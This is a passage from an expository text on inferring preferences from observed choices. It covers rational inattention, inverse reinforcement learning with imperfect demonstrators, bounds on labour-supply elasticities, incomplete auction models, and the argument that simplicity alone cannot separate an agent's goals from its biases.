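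Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to households' deductibles for car collision insurance. They combined many households' choices into inequalities that define the sharp set of preference parameters. The data fit expected utility with low risk aversion, provided that households consider different sets of options, each with at least two. The choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if they considered a limited set of options. This figure assumes that households maximise expected utility and have correct beliefs about claims. A household that overestimates its chance of an accident would also pay too much for a low deductible, even if it considered every option.

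### Information that costs something

People often overlook things because checking them takes effort. In models of rational inattention, the agent decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit against the effort, then takes the best action given what it has learned. The previous section described choices that fit some information the agent might have had. Here the agent selects that information, so its choices must also be consistent from one problem to the next.

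In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015), Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed that an agent's choices are consistent with some cost of information if and only if they satisfy two conditions. Their observer knows the payoffs and sees how often the agent takes each action in each true state, in several decision problems.

Suppose half of all machines have a hidden fault and an inspector must say which ones. The inspector earns £5 for each correct answer in one job and £10 in another. The first condition, "no improving action switches", is the one from the previous section. An inspector who was right only 40% of the time about both faulty and sound machines would fail it, because reversing every answer would raise the accuracy to 60%.

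The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares the two jobs. Suppose the inspector is right 80% of the time in the £5 job and 70% of the time in the £10 job. Inspecting one machine in each job then earns an average of $5\times0.8+10\times0.7=£11$ in total. Swapping the levels of care between the jobs would have earned $5\times0.7+10\times0.8=£11.50$ for the same total effort, so no cost of information can explain the choices. With more than two jobs, the observer must check every cycle in which each job takes the next one's level of care.

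An inspector who is right 70% of the time when a correct judgement earns £5, and 80% of the time when it earns £10, passes the test. The extra 10 percentage points of accuracy would add an average of 50p per machine at the lower reward and £1 at the higher one. Since the inspector took the extra care only at the higher reward, that care must cost between 50p and £1 per machine.

These limits depend on knowing the payoffs. If the inspector also took pride in correct answers, the observer would not know how much being careful was worth to the inspector. Multiplying all the payoffs and costs by the same number leaves every choice unchanged, so the observer cannot tell whether a careless worker cares little about the job or finds checking hard. To learn about rewards, the observer has to assume something about the cost of information instead.

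The usual assumption comes from information theory and leads back to logit choice, as Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Let $\mu(\omega)$ be the agent's prior probability of state $\omega$, $P(a|\omega)$ the chance that it takes action $a$ in that state, and $P(a)$ the average of that chance over all states. The agent chooses the probabilities to maximise

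$$\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\sum_aP(a|\omega)\Big[u(a,\omega)-\lambda\log\frac{P(a|\omega)}{P(a)}\Big].$$

The logarithms add up to the mutual information between the action and the state. It is zero if the agent acts in the same way whatever the state, and grows as the agent adapts its actions more closely to the facts. Each unit costs $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities in each state constrained to sum to 1, makes $u(a,\omega)-\lambda\log[P(a|\omega)/P(a)]$ equal for all the actions that the agent ever takes. Rearranging gives

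$$P(a|\omega)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_bP(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\lambda}}.$$

This is logit choice with an extra weight, $P(a)$, that favours actions that looked promising before the agent learned anything. If all the actions looked alike in advance, the weights are equal and the formula is ordinary logit.

When the weights are unequal, an observer who uses ordinary logit will mistake reputation for quality. Suppose a shopper can buy a familiar brand with a payoff of 0 or a new one whose payoff is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and $\lambda=1$. The shopper buys the new brand 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse. Ordinary logit would put the new brand's payoff at 1.93 when it is better and −0.07 when it is worse. Both figures are too high by 0.93, the logarithm of $P(\text{new})/P(\text{familiar})$. The new brand looks about as good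 as the familiar one even when it is worse, because the shopper often does not check.

If the new brand were better at least 73% of the time, the shopper would always buy it without checking. The familiar brand would then never enter the consideration set, and an observer could no longer infer from the purchases how much the shopper gains or loses in each state. Limited consideration can therefore result from sensibly saving effort rather than from a separate bias.

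William Hoiles, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak applied these methods to inverse reinforcement learning in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2020). They used a neural network to find groups of users with distinct commenting patterns and treated each group as one agent. They then tested whether any utility function, together with a cost of attending to information, could explain how the group commented. Most groups passed this test, and the fitted models predicted comments accurately.

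This test is easier to pass than Caplin and Dean's, because the utility function is unknown. Complete indifference would again fit any data, so the test is informative only if it rules out complete indifference. Passing also does not show that individual viewers weigh the cost of attention. The accurate predictions are stronger evidence, but other models might predict equally well.

### Several biases, one record

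In a 2018 review of behavioural public economics, which Manski and Sheshinski quote, Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky warn that many models of how people choose can account for the same choices. They add that economists find it very hard to agree on the right one, even when they know exactly what people would choose from every menu.

The example of the machine's owner shows how this affects the inferred rewards. The table gives three explanations for why the owner replaces 10% of good machines and 50% of worn ones, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0 for replacing. In the last row, the owner considers replacing the machine in only 60% of periods, keeps it in the others, and knows this about themselves.

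| Explanation | Keeping a good machine pays | Keeping a worn machine pays | Worn machines the owner would plan to replace, one period ahead | Worn machines replaced with a reminder every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2.92 | 1.45 | 50% | 50% |
| Sophisticated present bias, $\kappa=0.7$ | 2.71 | 1.03 | 61% | 50% |
| Limited attention | 2.62 | 0.42 | 83% | 76% |

A worn machine is worth more than three times as much to the unbiased owner as to the inattentive one, but further replacement records would not show which owner the observer is watching. An experiment might, since reminders would change only the inattentive owner's behaviour. An offer to fix next period's decision in advance would be less decisive, because both biased owners would want it. Evidence that people seek commitment therefore supports present bias only if the observer can rule out forgetfulness.

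Akgün and Gerasimou measured how serious the problem is in real choices, using two experiments by Paola Manzini with members of an online knitting community. In one, 277 people chose from every menu that could be made from four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus of two, four or five ponchos. For 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, a single ranking explained all of each person's choices.

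For everyone else, Akgün and Gerasimou tried the two models of limited attention described above and a model of shortlisting, in which a person discards some options by one criterion and then chooses by another. They also applied each model to 10,000 simulated people who chose at random. The table shows the share whose choices each model fits without error.

| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random choices | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random choices |
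|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting, strictest version | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Large menus overwhelm | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Removing an unnoticed option changes nothing | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

The last model fits the choices of everyone who chose among ponchos, but it also fits every set of random choices, so its fit is no evidence that people choose this way. It fits so easily partly because nobody chose from menus of three ponchos, so the data don't restrict what can be assumed about attention to those menus. With the dresses, the model fits people's choices much more often than random ones, which is better evidence, though it still fits more than a third of the random ones.

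Even when the last model fit a person's dress choices, those choices were compatible with an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou then discarded any combination if another with the same ranking had the person noticing at least as much on every menu and more on some, which cut the average to eight. The rule is reasonable if the observer wants to stay close to the assumption of full attention, but the choices do not support the rule.

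The alternative is to assume ordinary rationality and treat a few choices as mistakes. This usually meant changing one or two choices per person, and it left an average of only about one and a half possible preference rankings. For 68% of the dress choosers and 80% of the poncho choosers, the fit was closer than random choice would be likely to produce. None of the perfect fits from the two attention models passed that test. Assuming that these knitters maximise with occasional errors will therefore often give a more definite answer about what they like than modelling their attention. That answer is right only if the inconsistent choices were errors.

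## Agents that are nearly optimal in an unspecified way

An observer who treats a knitter's inconsistent choices as errors still has to decide how bad an error can be. The same question arises whenever the observer doesn't know what the agent's bias is. The machine's owner might replace machines out of habit, overlook some of the wear or misjudge how long a machine lasts. The observer may be willing to assume that the owner loses little by it, even without knowing which it is.

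If the owner may lose up to $L$ in total discounted value, the owner's policy $\pi$ need only satisfy

$$V_\pi(s)\ \ge\ V_{\pi'}(s)-L\quad\text{for every other policy } \pi' \text{ and every state } s.$$

Setting $L=0$ recovers the assumption of optimality. Each value is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. Allowing a loss $L > 0$ loosens every inequality by the same amount.

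The observer also has to fix the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, any reward function would fit the agent's choices if it were scaled down enough, because dividing every reward by a million also divides the loss from any policy by a million.

### The machine's owner without shocks

Suppose that the owner receives no shocks, always keeps a good machine and always replaces a worn one. A good machine wears out with probability 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, as before. The observer knows that keeping a good machine pays 1 and that replacing costs 1, and wants to know what keeping a worn machine pays. Call this $x$. The values of the owner's policy satisfy

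$$V(\text{good})=1+0.9\,[0.5\,V(\text{good})+0.5\,V(\text{worn})],\qquad V(\text{worn})=-1+0.9\,V(\text{good}),$$

which gives $V(\text{good})=3.79$ and $V(\text{worn})=2.41$.

The owner could instead keep a worn machine for ever and receive $x$ every period, for a total of $10x$. Replacing it is optimal only if $10x\le2.41$, so $x$ is at most 0.241. If the owner may lose up to $L$, the condition is $10x\le2.41+L$, so

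$$x\le0.241+0.1L.$$

The factor 0.1 is $1-\beta$. A payoff of 0.1 in every period adds up to 1 after discounting, so losing $L$ in total is the same as losing $0.1L$ per period forever.

$x$ can be as high as 0.341 with $L=1$ and can reach 1 with $L=7.59$, which would make a worn machine as good to run as a new one. Any value of $x$ above 0.241 fits once $L$ reaches $10x-2.41$, so the bound disappears as $L$ grows.

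The bound on $x$ also depends on whether the allowed loss covers a single decision or all of them together. Keeping a worn machine for one extra period and then replacing it would gain the owner $x+0.9\times2.41-2.41$, or $x-0.241$. An observer who allowed a loss of $L$ on that single decision could conclude only that $x$ is at most $0.241+L$. This slack is ten times larger than if $L$ limited the total loss, because the owner can repeat the mistake every time.

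### The slack that purchases need

Instead of assuming how far an agent falls short of optimal, the observer can calculate the smallest shortfall that would explain its choices. Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures this for a shopper. Afriat weakened the usual test by counting only comparisons with baskets that would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest $e$ at which the purchases no longer contradict one another. An extension of Afriat's theorem shows that a stable preference then explains the purchases if the shopper is allowed to waste up to a share $1-e$ of each budget.

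The inconsistent shopper from earlier spent £10 each week, though the other week's basket would have cost £8. If $e$ is above 0.8, each basket is still revealed preferred to the other. At 0.8 the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. The purchases therefore make sense if the shopper may waste 20% of the budget.

The same allowance weakens inferences about the consistent shopper, who chose the week-one basket over one that would have cost £8. If that shopper might waste more than 20% of the budget, we can no longer infer from the choice that they preferred the week-one basket.

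The index gives the smallest waste that could explain the purchases, and the actual waste may be much larger. Someone who follows a shopping list written by a person with quite different tastes could score a perfect 1. Choices can therefore show that an allowance is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the machine example, the owner's policy needs no slack because it is optimal for any $x$ up to 0.241, but this doesn't show that the owner is optimal.

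### Small losses and hours of work

Allowing for small losses can greatly change what we infer from people's choices. Labour economists want to know the elasticity of hours, the percentage by which people change their hours when take-home pay per hour changes by 1%. Studies of tax reforms often find values close to zero, while comparisons between countries suggest larger ones. In *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2012) asks whether people with a sizeable elasticity might be ignoring reforms because they lose little by doing so.

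The American tax reform of 1986 shows how little people could lose by not responding optimally to a tax change. Chetty calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.5, someone who earned $100,000 should have raised their earnings by $13,000. Not doing so would have cost them only about $1,000 a year, after allowing for the extra effort needed to earn more. Looking for the additional work might easily cost more than that. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500 a year. Studies of the reform found short-run responses only among top earners.

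Working slightly more or less than the best number of hours loses a person little, because utility is nearly flat around the best choice. If $\eta$ is the true elasticity, deviating from the best hours by a proportion $d$ costs about $d^2/(2\eta)$ of take-home earnings. A person who tolerates losing a share $\delta$ of those earnings may therefore deviate by up to $\sqrt{2\eta\delta}$, which is 14% for an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1%.

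People may be working too much before a reform and too little after it, or the reverse, so the observed response can be wrong by twice that amount. If $\hat\eta$ is the observed elasticity and $\Delta$ is the size of the change in the logarithm of take-home pay, then

$$|\hat\eta-\eta|\,\Delta\le2\sqrt{2\eta\delta}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $\eta$ gives the lower and upper limits,

$$\hat\eta+\frac{4\delta}{\Delta^2}\left(1\pm\sqrt{1+\frac{\hat\eta\,\Delta^2}{2\delta}}\right).$$

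The limits depend heavily on $\Delta$, because an agent loses more by ignoring a large change. The table gives the formula's limits for an observed elasticity of 0.2, then Chetty's results from pooling 15 estimates based on hours or taxable income.

| Evidence | Tolerated loss, as a share of take-home earnings | Elasticity of hours |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate of 0.2, from a 20% change in pay | 1% | 0.02 to 2.38 |
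| One estimate of 0.2, from a 40% change in pay | 1% | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 15 estimates | 0.5% | 0.33 |
| 15 estimates | 1% | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| 15 estimates | 5% | 0.15 to 1.23 |

(Chetty's text gives 2.3 for the first upper limit.) The pooled range contains only values that lie within every study's range. At a tolerated loss of 0.5%, the ranges share a single value, and at any smaller loss they share none. Like Afriat's index, the 0.5% figure is the least slack needed to fit the data.

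Pooling narrows the range so much because it assumes that everyone in the 15 studies has the same elasticity. It also makes the result sensitive to individual studies, since one biased estimate can set either limit. Chetty acknowledges both problems and adds that the bounds hold only if the model of work is correct apart from the frictions.

Chetty's analysis of whether people work at all gives a reason to doubt the shared elasticity. A mistake about whether to work costs much more than a mistake about how many hours to work. When the US government expanded a tax credit for low earners in the 1990s, someone undecided about a job paying $5,000 gained about $1,000 by taking it. A person already earning $5,000 received the credit anyway and gained only about $50 by adjusting their hours. If people tolerate the same 1% loss, an observed elasticity of 0.2 from a 20% change in pay therefore implies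 a true elasticity between 0.18 and 0.22 for the decision to work.

At that precision, the studies disagree. A single elasticity could fit them all only if people tolerated losses of 18%, so Chetty concludes that groups really differ in how readily they take jobs. They may differ as much in how they adjust their hours, but the estimates for hours are too imprecise to show it. If they do, the range of 0.28 to 0.54 does not describe any particular group.

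### What bids reveal without a full model of bidding

An observer can also assume only the parts of optimality that are easiest to defend. In an English auction, bidders call out rising prices until nobody will go higher. In the standard theory, each bidder holds down a button as the price climbs and releases it when the price reaches what the object is worth to them, so losing bids would equal the bidders' valuations. But in real auctions, people raise the price by large amounts or stay silent while others bid.

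Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, replace this theory with two assumptions. Bidders never bid more than the object is worth to them, and they never let a rival win at a price they are willing to beat. If the bidding ends at £100 and the smallest permitted increase is £1, someone who last bid £60 values the object at between £60 and £101, whereas the standard theory implies a value of exactly £60.

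To learn how valuations are distributed, Haile and Tamer assume that bidders' valuations are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that in auctions with two bidders, the losing bid is at most £100 in 51% of cases, and the winning bid plus the smallest allowed increase is at most £100 in 36%. The loser's valuation lies between these two amounts, so it is at most £100 in 36% to 51% of auctions. If $F$ is the probability that any one bidder's valuation is at most £100, the lower of two valuations is at most £100 with probability $1-(1-F)^2$, so $F$ is between 0.2 and 0.3. If bidders behaved as in the standard theory and the smallest increase were negligible, the two limits on $F$ would coincide.

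Haile and Tamer applied the method to timber-cutting contracts that the US Forest Service auctioned in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. The median winning bid was $55,623 and the median gap between the top two bids was only $309, so the bounds on the distribution of valuations are tight. The bounds on the most profitable reserve price, the lowest bid the seller should accept, are wider. If allowing the harvest costs the Forest Service $20 per thousand board feet of timber, the best reserve is between $62 and $110. If it costs $80, the range is $98 to $126.

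The actual reserve averaged about $54, below both ranges. It would have had to be nearly twice as high before more than 15% of tracts went unsold. How much a higher reserve would have been worth depends on the cost. With a cost of $80, a reserve in the middle of the range would have raised profit by $7 to $15 per thousand board feet, but with a cost of $20 the effect would have been between a loss of $3 and a gain of $7. The Forest Service also has aims other than profit, such as supplying timber and looking after forests.

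The limits on the timber valuations are tight partly because the second assumption allows bidders no error. If bidders would pass up a profit of up to $L$, the upper limit on each loser's valuation would rise by $L$. If $L$ were 5% of the median winning bid, it would be about nine times the median gap between the top two bids. The assumption is plausible when all the bidders are in the room and can respond, but less so in online auctions with a fixed closing time, where a last-second bid may leave rivals no time to respond.

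Later work relaxes other parts of the model. *Incomplete English auction models with heterogeneity* (Chesher and Rosen, 2017) keeps the two bidding assumptions but allows valuations to be related, for instance because all the bidders can see a feature of the object that the researcher cannot. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2021) uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to infer valuations while assuming little about what bidders know.

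### Games without equilibrium

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (2008), drop the assumption of equilibrium and assume only that each player's action is a best response to some belief about what the others will do. They can strengthen this assumption by requiring players to believe that their rivals are rational, to believe that their rivals believe the same of others, and so on. Actions that remain possible however many of these requirements are added are called rationalisable.

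Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. Each would earn its own amount $t$ if it entered alone, $t-3$ if both entered, and nothing if it stayed out. Both firms know all the payoffs. A firm with $t$ above 3 enters whatever its rival does, and one with $t$ below 0 stays out. If $t$ is between 0 and 3, either choice is rational under some belief about the rival. But if a firm with $t=2$ faces a rival with $t=5$ and believes the rival is rational, it will expect the rival to enter, so it will stay out.

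If both firms have $t=2$, any outcome is possible, and further rounds of reasoning rule none out. Both might enter and lose money because each expected the other to stay out. Equilibrium also permits all four outcomes here if firms may choose at random. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that equilibrium therefore adds nothing to two rounds of rationality in this game. But if firms cannot randomise, equilibrium requires exactly one of them to enter.

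Even one round of rationality limits what profits can be. If both firms enter in 40% of markets, then $t$ must be at least 0 for both firms in at least 40% of markets, and it can be above 3 for both firms in at most 40%.

The result does not extend to all games. When firms do not know each other's payoffs and the game has several equilibria, assuming equilibrium narrows the identified set further than assuming rationality does. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays their own bid, rationalisability sets only an upper limit on the bid for a given valuation. Aguirregabiria's *Comment* (2007) extends some of the analysis to a simple game played over time.

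Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021), in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, review many more studies that derive inequalities from optimising behaviour and use them directly for estimation. Researchers can use this approach to study problems in which neither they nor the decision maker could be expected to calculate the best action.

### Learning from imperfect experts

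If several agents share the same rewards, an imperfect one can reveal something that an optimal one does not. Suppose a second machine owner keeps worn machines for ever, and the observer knows that this owner loses at most $K$ by it. Starting with a worn machine, the second owner gets $10x$ and could have had 2.41 by replacing machines as the first owner does. Therefore $10x\ge2.41-K$, or

$$x\ge0.241-0.1K.$$

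If the first owner is optimal and $K$ is 1, $x$ lies between 0.141 and 0.241. The first owner's choices alone gave no lower limit on $x$, because replacing a worn machine is optimal no matter how badly it runs.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, develop the general version, in which the observer sees an optimal expert and several imperfect ones, and has some idea of how far each falls short. A racing company, for example, might observe professional, test and trainee drivers. The optimal expert's behaviour shows that the actions it avoids are no better than the ones it takes, and the imperfect experts' behaviour limits how much worse those actions can be. An imperfect expert is useful only if it sometimes does what the optimal one never does and its maximum loss is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of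 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so a limit of 10 or more on an expert's loss adds no information. The observer also needs enough data to estimate each additional expert's behaviour.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its loss, and the observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit. If the machine's two owners each lose at most 1, $x$ lies between 0.141 and 0.341. This range is useful, but it does not show which owner has the better policy.

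Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect demonstrators can be enough to recover the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. Together, the demonstrators must rule out every reward under which that policy would do badly. This requires some of the declared limits on their losses to be nearly exact, so that a demonstrator's loss under some suitable reward almost reaches its limit. It is hard to know losses this precisely when nobody knows the reward.

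The paper also compares this approach with methods that fit a single reward to all the demonstrations, either by assuming noisy choice or by ranking the demonstrators. It constructs cases in which the approach's error can be made as small as desired while the error of those methods stays above a fixed amount. But the guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards the observer is looking for.

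If the observer sets the limit on an owner's loss too low, the inferred range can exclude the true value. Suppose $x$, the payoff from keeping a worn machine, is really 0.041, so the second owner loses 2, but the observer believes that this owner loses at most 0.5. The observer will conclude that $x$ is between 0.191 and 0.241, a narrow range that is consistent with everything both owners do.

### Choosing the size of the loss

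Only information from outside the choices can justify a value for $L$. Chetty treats 1% as a plausible benchmark and argues that people are unlikely to tolerate losing 5% of their earnings every year. This judgement is difficult to check because measuring someone's loss requires knowing their objective.

When researchers do know the objective, they have sometimes found much larger losses, as with the tennis servers and the car rental company described earlier. These cases do not show how much an ordinary worker loses, but they show that experience and high stakes do not guarantee a small $L$.

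An observer who cannot choose a value for $L$ can still work out how large it would have to be to overturn a particular conclusion. The claim that a worn machine pays less than 0.3 no longer follows once the owner might be losing 0.59, but the claim that it pays less than a good machine holds unless the owner might be losing at least 7.59. With a loss that large, keeping a worn machine would pay 1 per period, or 10 in total, and the owner would be giving up about three quarters of that total. An observer who finds this implausible can accept the second claim without knowing the owner's bias or its exact cost.

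## Agents whose decision procedure is unknown

An observer who assumes only that the machine's owner loses little still makes an assumption about how the owner decides. Without that assumption, the observer knows neither what the owner wants nor how the owner turns those wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the owner's behaviour then does not rule out any reward function.

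A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An explanation of a policy $\pi$ is a pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. When the decision procedure is unknown, the family of behavioural models includes every function from rewards to policies. One of these planners returns $\pi$ for every reward, so every reward is part of some explanation of $\pi$, and the identified set includes every reward.

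### Six explanations of one owner

Suppose the owner never replaces a machine, even a worn one. The true payoff from running a machine is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is worn, and replacing it costs 1, but the owner considers only the current period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a wear rate of 0.5, a good machine is worth 1.82 to this owner and would be worth 3.79 if they replaced worn machines.

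The table compares this explanation with five others that fit the same behaviour. A helper who accepts an explanation follows the policy that maximises the reward in that explanation. The last column gives the value of that policy if the explanation in the top row is true and the machine starts out good.

| How the owner chooses | What the owner gets | What a helper would do | Value to the owner |
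|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate reward | 1 for running a good machine, 0 for a worn one, −1 for replacing | Replace worn machines | 3.79 |
| Optimally | 1 for running any machine, −1 for replacing | Keep every machine | 1.82 |
| Highest immediate reward | 1 for keeping a machine, 0 for replacing | Keep every machine | 1.82 |
| Keeps machines whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything | −10 to 3.79 |
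| Lowest immediate reward | −1 for keeping a machine, 0 for replacing | Replace every period | −10 |
| Lowest immediate reward | −1 for running a good machine, 0 for a worn one, 1 for replacing | Replace every period | −10 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three kinds of explanation degenerate, because anyone can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the agent. In the first, the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it did and maximises that reward. In the second, it has no reward and a planner that ignores rewards. In the third, it gets a penalty for doing what it did and minimises its reward. The bottom row of the table comes from a different trick, which works on any explanation. There, the sign of the true reward is reversed and the owner pursues the reversed reward as badly as possible.

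Watching the owner with other machines would rule out some rows of the table without ruling out any reward. A planner's output can depend on the environment as well as the reward, so a planner that returns the owner's actual behaviour in every environment would again fit all the observations, whatever the reward.

The helper also can't avoid the risk of a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If the machine's rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 20, so the helper always risks losing at least 10.

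### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

When many explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this rule does not pick out the intended explanation. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any explanation of a policy contains the policy, since a program can recover it by applying the planner to the reward. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than its simplest explanation. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. For example, let $p_\pi$ be the planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$. Then for every pair $(p,R)$ that explains $\pi$,

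$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_1\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as complex as the original.

A degenerate explanation can use the shortest program for a person's behaviour and call the whole program the planner, even if that program works by computing the person's true goals and biases. The explanation therefore doesn't need an enormous list of what the person would do in every situation.

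The argument assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the intended explanation has the shortest code, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Other measures of complexity do not obviously help. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent planner about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate explanation puts nearly all its complexity into one of the two. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude the three basic kinds of degenerate explanation, but an explanation could still meet the requirement by using one kind in some states and another elsewhere.

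The proof establishes a near-tie. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a degenerate explanation that needed 20 more bits than the intended one would be about a million times less likely. To conclude that simplicity favours degenerate explanations, we also need to know that the intended explanation is considerably more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and give several reasons for it. The intended explanation must specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions. A particular division of behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Finally, people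 have been looking for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years.

These reasons are plausible, but none of them is based on measuring the length of a program. In the machine example, the intended explanation is about as simple as the others. The argument against relying on simplicity is more secure for the reversed explanation, because there the argument needs no conjecture. The reversed and intended explanations differ by at most a short instruction, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

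### Economists' versions of the result

Economists had already found that assuming rationality alone rules out very little behavior when the observer is free to choose the payoffs. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, studied games in which players have private information. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes does better. Ledyard proved that any combination of undominated strategies is an equilibrium of some game in which every player ranks the outcomes as before but may care more or less about the differences between them.

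A choice between gambles shows why this freedom matters. Someone who takes £1 for certain over a 99% chance of £1,000 seems to be making a mistake, but the choice is optimal if they would gain at least 99% as much utility from £1 as from £1,000.

*Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (Zambrano, 2004) gives a similar result for a single agent. If the observer knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could come from an agent who maximises utility over time.

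In the 2014 review, Rust treats the failure to identify rewards in dynamic discrete choice models as a special case of Ledyard's result. Rust admits that structural economists have become so good at finding objectives that make behaviour optimal that they can hardly define a bad decision. Rust argues that behavioural economists should not expect an easier task, because they allow a wider class of theories and the identification problem is already severe under rationality. Rust still wants economists to study behavioural theories, because episodes such as the mortgage boom before 2008 led Rust to conclude that many people and institutions behave far from optimally.

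In the machine example, the owner always replaced worn machines, so an observer who assumed the owner was optimal could infer that the reward for running a worn machine was at most 0.241. An observer who allows any planner cannot infer even that limit.

### Why more data and computing power do not help

Some AI researchers want to build systems that learn people's goals and then pursue them better than people can. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only needs to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, but considers even it wide open.

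Predictive accuracy, which machine-learning researchers normally use to choose between models, cannot help here, because the table already predicts perfectly and every explanation in the identified set agrees with it. A system that copied the table would do only as well as the person. To do better, it has to identify which choices are mistakes, which is why Christiano writes of inverse reinforcement learning that "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In the machine example, keeping a worn machine is a mistake under the top row of the table and a preference under the row below it.

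Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational. The improved routes in Google Maps are consistent with this. But Christiano doubts that such models would be adequate for designing a city or running a company, and expects that describing how people fall short of their goals would be as hard as describing all of their behaviour. The question of what a person is optimising may not even have a definite answer. Someone who asked it about the human brain might well answer reproductive success, which is not what people usually mean by their goals.

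The argument does not apply where imitation is good enough. It also leaves an observer free to assume something about how people make mistakes, and several researchers have tested how much such assumptions help.

### Choosing from a list of decision rules

An observer who controls the objective can study the decision procedure separately. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, did this with 257 students at four colleges in California. In each round, the experimenters drew six balls with replacement from one of two bingo cages, and the students had to say which cage the balls came from. Four of the six balls in cage A were marked N, and three of the six in cage B. The students also knew the prior probability of cage A, which was a third, a half or two thirds.

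With three priors and seven possible numbers of Ns, there are 21 situations and 2,097,152 rules for choosing a cage. El-Gamal and Grether considered only the 512 rules that set a cutoff for each prior and have the student choose cage A when the number of Ns exceeds it. They also assumed that students sometimes ignore their rule and guess.

Bayes' rule, which combines the prior and the sample correctly, fitted the 4,520 choices better than any other single rule. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed for two rules, they classified 162 students as following Bayes' rule and 95 as following "representativeness", choosing the cage that the sample most resembles and ignoring the prior. The two rules give different answers in only two of the 21 situations. In those two, by their counts, 60% of the choices agreed with Bayes' rule.

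This result also depends on the assumed form of error. El-Gamal and Grether assume that students guess equally often whether the evidence is clear or evenly balanced. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 221 of the students with a model that makes errors more likely when the evidence is balanced. Their model fits the choices much better, and under it the typical student gives too much weight to the sample, as representativeness predicts. In another version, where errors come only from miscalculating the odds, the typical student is Bayesian again, but that version fits less well.

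The students' beliefs are even harder to recover than their rules. Mu and colleagues describe two hypothetical students who hold very different beliefs but make almost the same choices. When the correct probability of cage A is 90%, their formulas imply that one student believes it is 85% and chooses A 97% of the time, while the other believes it is 50.4% but chooses A 99% of the time because they respond very strongly to tiny differences.

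All of these analyses assume that the students were trying to name the right cage. A student who wanted to name the wrong cage but always read the evidence backwards would make the same choices. The experimenters had good reason to dismiss that possibility, since they offered some students $10 for a correct answer, but the choices alone could not rule it out. Houser and Winter (2001) used a similar approach for decisions over time, in an experiment that fixed all of the subjects' preferences except their impatience.

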